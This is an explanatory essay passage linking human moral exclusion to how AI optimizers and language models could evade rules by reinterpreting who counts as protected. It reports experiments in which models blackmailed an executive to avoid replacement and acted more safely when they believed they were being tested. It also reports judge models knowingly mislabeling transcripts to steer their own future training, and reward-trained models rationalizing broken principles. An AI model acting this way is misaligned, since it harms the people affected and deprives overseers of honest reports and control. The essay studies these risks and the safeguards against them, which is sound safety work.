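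Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents also works only if those beliefs are wrong. The Eagles and the Rattlers knew fairly accurately how much they despised each other, and every shared meal confirmed it. PsyPost's *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides* mentions a 2018 field experiment in which paying people to follow opposing political views on social media increased their polarization. For conflicts where the beliefs are false, Beyond Conflict's *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025), a guide for practitioners, includes an endorsement from someone with long experience of reconciliation work, who recalls that adversaries needed years of sustained contact to see how wrong they had been about each other. This person hopes that correcting such beliefs before the groups meet will make dialogue easier, which is reasonable but based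 on experience rather than a trial.

### Taking the decision away from people who stand to gain

All these remedies try to change the people in the conflict. Another approach is to let someone else decide. A professor who has to judge a complaint against a close friend can pass it to an ombudsman, and a town can take a water dispute to court.

The arbiter doesn't have to be perfectly impartial to improve the outcome. Suppose some extra water is worth 6 to the upper town, and the lower town would lose 10 by giving it up. If the upper town's council gives the lower town's losses a weight of 0.5, it counts the loss as 5 and takes the water. An arbiter who also favours the upper town, but gives the lower town's losses a weight of 0.8, counts the loss as 8 and refuses to let the upper town take the water.

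The experiments on self-interest bias support this approach indirectly, since people judged norm violations objectively when they had nothing to gain. But someone with nothing to gain can still be prejudiced, like the participants in Krosch and Amodio's study who gave less money to the more stereotypically Black face. An arbiter also needs independent information. A council could choose which wells to measure, much as the shopper avoids learning how the grapes were picked, and an honest judge who relied on the council's figures would reach the council's conclusion.

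Rights held by everyone also protect people by making it less useful to redraw a group's boundary. If every household on the river has a right to the same minimum of water, the upper town gains nothing by deciding that the hamlet belongs to the lower town. The council might still dislike the hamlet or think it undeserving, but the hamlet's households would keep their right to the minimum.

The United States after the Civil War shows how much legal rights depend on enforcement. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 promised equal protection of the laws to any person, and the Fifteenth, two years later, barred racial discrimination in voting. Southern states nevertheless took the vote from most Black citizens by the early twentieth century. In 1896, the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, reasoning that separate could still be equal. This reading of "equal" let the judges allow the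 exclusion without denying that Black Americans were persons. In 1954, the Court rejected that reasoning for public schools, and the same constitutional promise that had been read to permit segregation helped to end it. This history shows that judges can share the prejudices of the people they judge, but one country's history can't show how much courts and rights protect people in general.

Courts also depend on someone being willing to object. Susan Opotow proposes protecting dissent as a safeguard against moral exclusion, but warns that it can narrow the scope of justice as well as widen it. Both kinds of dissent appeared at Robbers Cave. When one truck seemed unfit for the trip to Arkansas, an Eagle named Clark suggested that everyone go together, while a Rattler named Simpson wanted the Rattlers to go alone. After the groups had begun to mix, the main dissenter was Mason, who had led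 the Eagles during the tournament. He made friends with individual Rattlers but wanted the Eagles to do things without them, and the others followed him less and less.

A rule that protects dissent would have protected Mason as well as Clark. In the upper town, it would protect both a councillor who wants to keep the promise of water and one who wants to break it. In a drought, though, the first councillor is more likely to need the protection, because she is asking her neighbours to go short for people they may already blame for the shortage, while the second is offering them more water.

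## Could an artificial optimizer escape its constraints in the same way?

An optimizer is a system that searches for the action that scores highest on some objective, and a constraint limits which actions it may take, however high they score. Suppose the upper town hands its sluice to an automatic controller that scores higher the more water reaches the town's fields. The council adds a constraint that the controller must not harm people. This rule binds the controller only as far as it applies the word "people" correctly. Any definition of "people" that leaves out the families downstream lets the controller send more water to the fields and score higher. Reclassification means deciding that a case falls outside the category a rule protects, without changing the rule itself.

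Writers on AI safety have compared this problem with two human habits. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on an AI safety reference site, compares it to businesses that respond to a new law by doing the nearest thing the law still allows. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) takes its definition of motivated reasoning in AI systems from Kunda. Both comparisons cover rules of any kind, while the parallel with moral exclusion concerns only rules about whom to protect.

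### Three ways around a rule

The controller could exploit a gap in its classifier, a separate program that sorts cases into people and everything else. Suppose the engineers trained the classifier on the register of houses along the river. Fruit pickers who live in caravans downstream aren't on the register, so the classifier misses them. The controller compares thousands of timetables for the sluice, and the highest-scoring one that the classifier allows dries up the pump at the caravan site. The classifier still sorts cases as it did before, and the search has found one that it already got wrong.

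The controller's interpretation of the rule could also drift. Suppose it decides for itself what the rule means, and the council keeps retraining it to produce bigger harvests. Training then strengthens whatever interpretations go with big harvests. A version that counts a well as dry only after three days without water will outscore one that counts it as dry on the first day. After many rounds, the controller may follow a much weaker rule than the one the council wrote, though nobody chose to weaken it.

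A more capable system might reason about what a person is and revise the concept. It might conclude that "people" in a rule written by the council must mean the people the council answers to. This is the closest of the three to what the human council did when it decided that the hamlet had always belonged to the lower town. A controller that exploits a gap is more like the engineer at the sluice, since neither makes a judgment about the people who go without water.

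### When reinterpreting the rule is cheap

In the earlier illustration of moral weights, a person who took something from a rival could talk herself into caring less about him, and *c* measured how hard that was. With a harm *H* of 10 and *c* equal to 20, her guilt and effort totaled 7.5. Now suppose *H* is the penalty a system would incur if the rule fully covered its victim, and *c* is only 2 because the system can easily reinterpret the rule.

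The formula for the best weight, 1 − *H*/*c*, gives −4. The weight can't go below zero, so it falls to 0 and the penalty disappears. That leaves only the effort of reinterpreting the rule, which is (2/2)(1 − 0)² = 1, so any gain above 1 outweighs it.

A low *c* also means that the penalty for taking soon stops rising as the harm gets worse. The penalty can never exceed *c*/2, because that is the penalty for reinterpreting the rule completely. The person's penalty reaches its maximum of 10 when the harm is 20. The system's penalty reaches its maximum of 1 when the harm is only 2, so raising the harm from 10 to 1,000 would add nothing to it.

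The numbers are invented, and a real system's *c* need not be low. A person finds it hard to care less partly because she doesn't want to think of herself as unfair. For a machine, *c* depends on how clearly people worded the rule and on whether anything penalizes a convenient reading of it.

A controller that exploits a gap has no weight to lower, but searching gives it a similar advantage. Suppose the classifier wrongly exempts 1% of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent of one another. If the controller considers *n* such plans, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for 10 plans, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000. Real mistakes tend to cluster, with similar plans passing or failing together, so the true chances would be lower. Even so, a classifier that does well on ordinary cases may do badly against a controller that searches through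 many plans.

### Why examples don't settle who counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). He was responding to Bill Hibbard's proposal to train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then make that happiness the goal of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would not make a mistake that is obvious to any human.

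Yudkowsky argued that training examples can't settle whether a machine is mistaken to count microscopic smiley faces as smiles. If the machine has seen smiles labeled as smiles, and frowns, cats and boats labeled as something else, its examples fit a concept that includes microscopic smiley faces as well as one that excludes them. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. However many pictures people label, an astronomical number of these divisions will still fit every label. The concept the machine learns therefore depends on how it generalizes, and it may not generalize as its makers would.

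The same problem arises with the concept of "people". Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was publicly disputed. He points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether turning off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition.

In *Unnatural Categories*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky explains why such cases are hard even for people. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. We call only the second fatal because we care much more about brains. He calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it, and personhood is one of his examples. No experiment can show whether someone is a person until people agree which facts matter.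 The council's rule depends on a category of this kind, and the council may never have discussed where its boundary lies.

People might try to fix the rule one case at a time. Arbital imagines programmers whose AI pursues human happiness and plans to give people heroin. When they penalize that, it switches to cocaine. When they ban every listed drug, it looks for an unlisted one. When they ban forcing drugs on people, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin. Each time, the AI picks the allowed plan closest to the one just blocked. On the river, the council might add the caravans to the register, then find the next year that a row of houseboats had gone dry.

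The argument applies only if the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, there are too many options for anyone to check, and its makers can't specify exactly what they value. A program that plays noughts and crosses can't get around a ban on the centre square, because the board has only nine squares and none of the others is a near-copy of the centre. In a comment on the page, a critic objected that sensible people would not build a system that maximizes something subject to a list of exceptions, because that design is plainly hopeless. The reply was that other designs may also end up searching a very large range of options for the highest score. The exchange did not settle whether they would.

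### What language models changed

In 2008, no machine could sensibly answer whether a microscopic smiley face was a smile. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models have made one part of the problem, specifying what people value, easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected. He treats getting a machine to pursue those values as a separate problem. He says GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person and would give its judgment when asked. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

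If Barnett is right, the simplest gaps should become rarer. A language model can identify fruit pickers in caravans as people without a register. Cases like Schiavo's remain because people disagree about them, which leaves no settled answer for a model that matches an average person.

People tend to judge in their own favour when they have a conflict of interest, so an average person is also a doubtful standard in such cases. The more important question about language models is therefore whether their judgment stays the same when a different interpretation would bring a higher reward.

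### Training a model to want the other answer

Howe and Carroll tested this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five settings. In one, they rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests, such as giving instructions for robbing a bank. In the others, they rewarded consistently recommending one kind of choice, such as a payoff now over a larger one later.

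They then gave the trained model a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite behavior, and asked it to reason through them before answering. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote increasingly strained justifications. It once reasoned that writing a racist essay would benefit society because the essay would anger people and lead them to act against racism. In another case, the principles favored long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff. It misread a principle about helpfulness and played down another by remarking that the money might not be needed in a year.

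A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how strained the reasoning was on a five-point scale. As a check, one researcher separately rated 50 examples. The ratings matched in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, so the rise in strained reasoning is probably not just a quirk of Gemini's ratings.

This resembles the drift that could weaken the council's rule, except that the model saw the constitution only after training, so the reward can't have favored a lax reading of it. The reward taught the model a habit, and when the model was later given a rule against that habit, it interpreted the rule to allow it. In the main version of the test, the prompt also asked the model to say which answer it thought correct before considering the principles, an order that encourages excuses. When Howe and Carroll told the model to follow the principles rigorously, it complied more often, but in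 most settings compliance still fell as training continued.

The evidence comes from one small model, and Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. Their reward always opposed the rules, and they say it is hard to believe that a leading AI company would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with the rules it will have to follow. Nobody knows whether a model trained on 5% such data would bend its rules 5% of the time or not at all. The model never decided that somebody did not count as a person. It misread rules about harm and money, which makes it more plausible that a model could misread a rule about people but doesn't show that one has.

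### Changing the verdict by changing its consequences

A newer experiment comes closer to reclassification because it changes what is at stake while keeping the case the same. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge another model's conduct. The judges read 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction from its operator, the person or company deploying it, for ethical reasons such as not wanting to help run mass surveillance. The judges had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

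In one version of the prompt, the judges read that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. In another, they read that developers would do this with transcripts labeled "compliant". Most of the mislabeling came from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when the correct label would have discouraged refusals, and in 16.7% when the consequences were reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. Each percentage is based on 90 answers. The transcripts were identical in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the difference.

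The written reasoning shows at least two ways the judge reached the wrong label. Sometimes it wrote that "non-compliant" was the literal answer and gave the other label anyway, which is a knowing misreport. In other cases, it reinterpreted the question. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge decided that the "genuine operator" was Anthropic, whose guidelines the refusing model had obeyed, so it counted the refusal as compliance. This is reclassification, because the judge kept the rule about following the operator but changed who the operator was.

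The judges had nothing obvious to gain, though, and their reasoning cited moral objections. They bent the rule to protect the people under surveillance, whereas moral exclusion takes protection away. In that respect, they resemble the councillor who thinks she is doing right more than a town that wants more water. Some of the reasoning did mention the judge's own future, as when one Opus 4.8 judge described the correct label as training "future versions of me" to stop refusing.

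Models from other developers mislabeled between about 1% and 14% of cases in the version that penalized refusals. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so they warn against ranking the models by these rates. Other models might mislabel cases about other issues.

### Breaking a rule without reinterpreting it

Other models have broken rules without any reinterpretation. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes simulations in which language models ran a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs, and most of the 16 models tested did so at least some of the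 time.

These models behaved badly almost only when interests conflicted. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflicting goal, no model attempted blackmail, and only one model leaked a confidential document, in a single run. This pattern resembles Bar-Tal's conflict model, except that the language models rarely wrote anything suggesting that the executive had lost the protection of ordinary norms. Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical" but still considered it the most effective option. It treated the ethical rule as applying to the executive but gave more weight to its own continued operation.

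Some of the reasoning came closer to the excuses people make. One model wrote that its ethical framework permitted self-preservation when it served the company, although nobody had given it that rule. Others cited the executive's affair as a reason to distrust his character, which is similar to deciding that a victim deserves what happens to him.

Anthropic also prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model classified the situation as real 21.4% of the time and as a test 64.8% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as a test. Tests could therefore make models look safer than they are. But Anthropic did not control which runs the model classified as real, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined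 its choice. The model might also be less likely to classify the scenario as a test when it was already heading toward blackmail.

In 2026, AI agents also broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests, but a break-in alone doesn't show whether an agent had reclassified its target or mistaken it for part of the test.

### What a machine may lack

People narrow their scope of justice partly to keep thinking well of themselves. Nobody has shown that a language model has a self-image to protect, and an optimizer doesn't need one to escape its constraints. The resident of the upper town must believe her excuse for it to relieve her guilt, but a controller that exploits a gap in its constraints gets the extra water whether or not it has anything like a belief. So the controller isn't limited by plausibility, as human excuses are.

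Without a self-image, a model also has no guilt to relieve after doing harm, so it lacks that reason to think less of its victims. For a model to gradually lower its standards to fit what it has already done, as people do, it would need some other mechanism, such as further training on the harmful behavior.

Fear and rivalry are also unproven in machines. The models in Anthropic's scenarios wrote about threats to their existence and sometimes wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell whether this came from anything like a desire to survive, from faulty reasoning about what the company needed, or from suspicion about the scenario, and suspected a combination. A model trained on what people have written about the fear of death could produce such sentences without being afraid.

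Models also don't seem to copy human motivated reasoning automatically. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on language models with no assigned personality, and found that the models did not reproduce the human pattern. But in Howe and Carroll's experiment, the bias grew with training on a conflicting reward. If both results hold, a machine's bias depends more on what its training rewarded than on habits it picked up from human writing. Developers can change the reward, unlike a town's need for water in a drought, which nobody can remove.

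The comparison is less reassuring at scale. A councillor who misreads the rule has colleagues who may read it differently, but a thousand copies of one controller would probably all misread it the same way, and every river they managed could lose water.

### Closing the gaps

The simplest safeguard is to state the rule more precisely. Lynch and colleagues told their judges that a model which refuses, delays or questions an instruction is non-compliant even if its reasons are ethical. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, and most of its other answers became refusals to give a label. But the stricter wording still left room for reinterpretation, since the Sonnet judge that redefined "operator" did so under it. Giving the judges a formal option to decline also helped, though Claude models with that option still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases under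 the original wording. Anthropic's instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage had a weaker effect, cutting blackmail by Claude Opus 4 from 96% to 37%.

Arbital suggests working from a list of approved actions. A controller limited to ten timetables that people have examined can't create an eleventh that dries up the caravan site. But it also can't respond to a flood that none of the ten was designed for, and the people approving the timetables still have to consider the caravans.

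When it is unclear whether something counts as a person, the system could treat it as protected. It could set the threshold as the village guard does, by comparing how bad each mistake would be. If exempting a person by mistake is 99 times as bad as protecting something that isn't a person, the system should protect anything with at least a 1% chance of being one. The estimate of that chance must come from something that doesn't gain by lowering it. Otherwise, training will push the estimate below 1%, even if the threshold stays the same.

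An independent check has a similar problem. Howe and Carroll had a small model check whether the trained model's answers followed the constitution. It correctly flagged some violations when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answers after reading the reasoning, and this happened more often as training went on. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases. Using a large model to check everything is expensive, so Howe and Carroll suggest also looking for ways to read a model's internal activity directly. A cheaper partial remedy is to judge some answers without the reasoning. Penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning is riskier, because earlier research found that models can learn to hide it.

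These safeguards assume that "people" should keep the meaning its authors gave it, but some revisions are improvements. In *Unnatural Categories*, Yudkowsky says that moral arguments exist to draw and redraw such boundaries, and a machine that could never revise its idea of a person would preserve its makers' mistakes. But a clever argument might persuade it to drop a protection that ought to stay. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments meant to undermine our moral beliefs by pointing to their evolutionary origins. These are arguments for drastic changes to human values, so Dale and Saad think that such arguments, and perhaps other philosophical ones, could lead an AI system to change its values drastically too.

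A developer could check whether a revision is convenient by presenting the same case again with the consequences reversed, as Lynch and colleagues did. This is easier with a machine than with a person, because the developer can start from an identical copy that has no memory of the first answer. If the controller excludes the caravans when water is valuable and includes them when the fields are flooded, its interest is shaping its idea of a person. If the answer stays the same, the revision may still be wrong, but the controller probably didn't adopt it for the water. The check would miss a gap in a fixed classifier that leaves out the fruit pickers in both wet and dry years, so someone would still have to go downstream and see who lives there.
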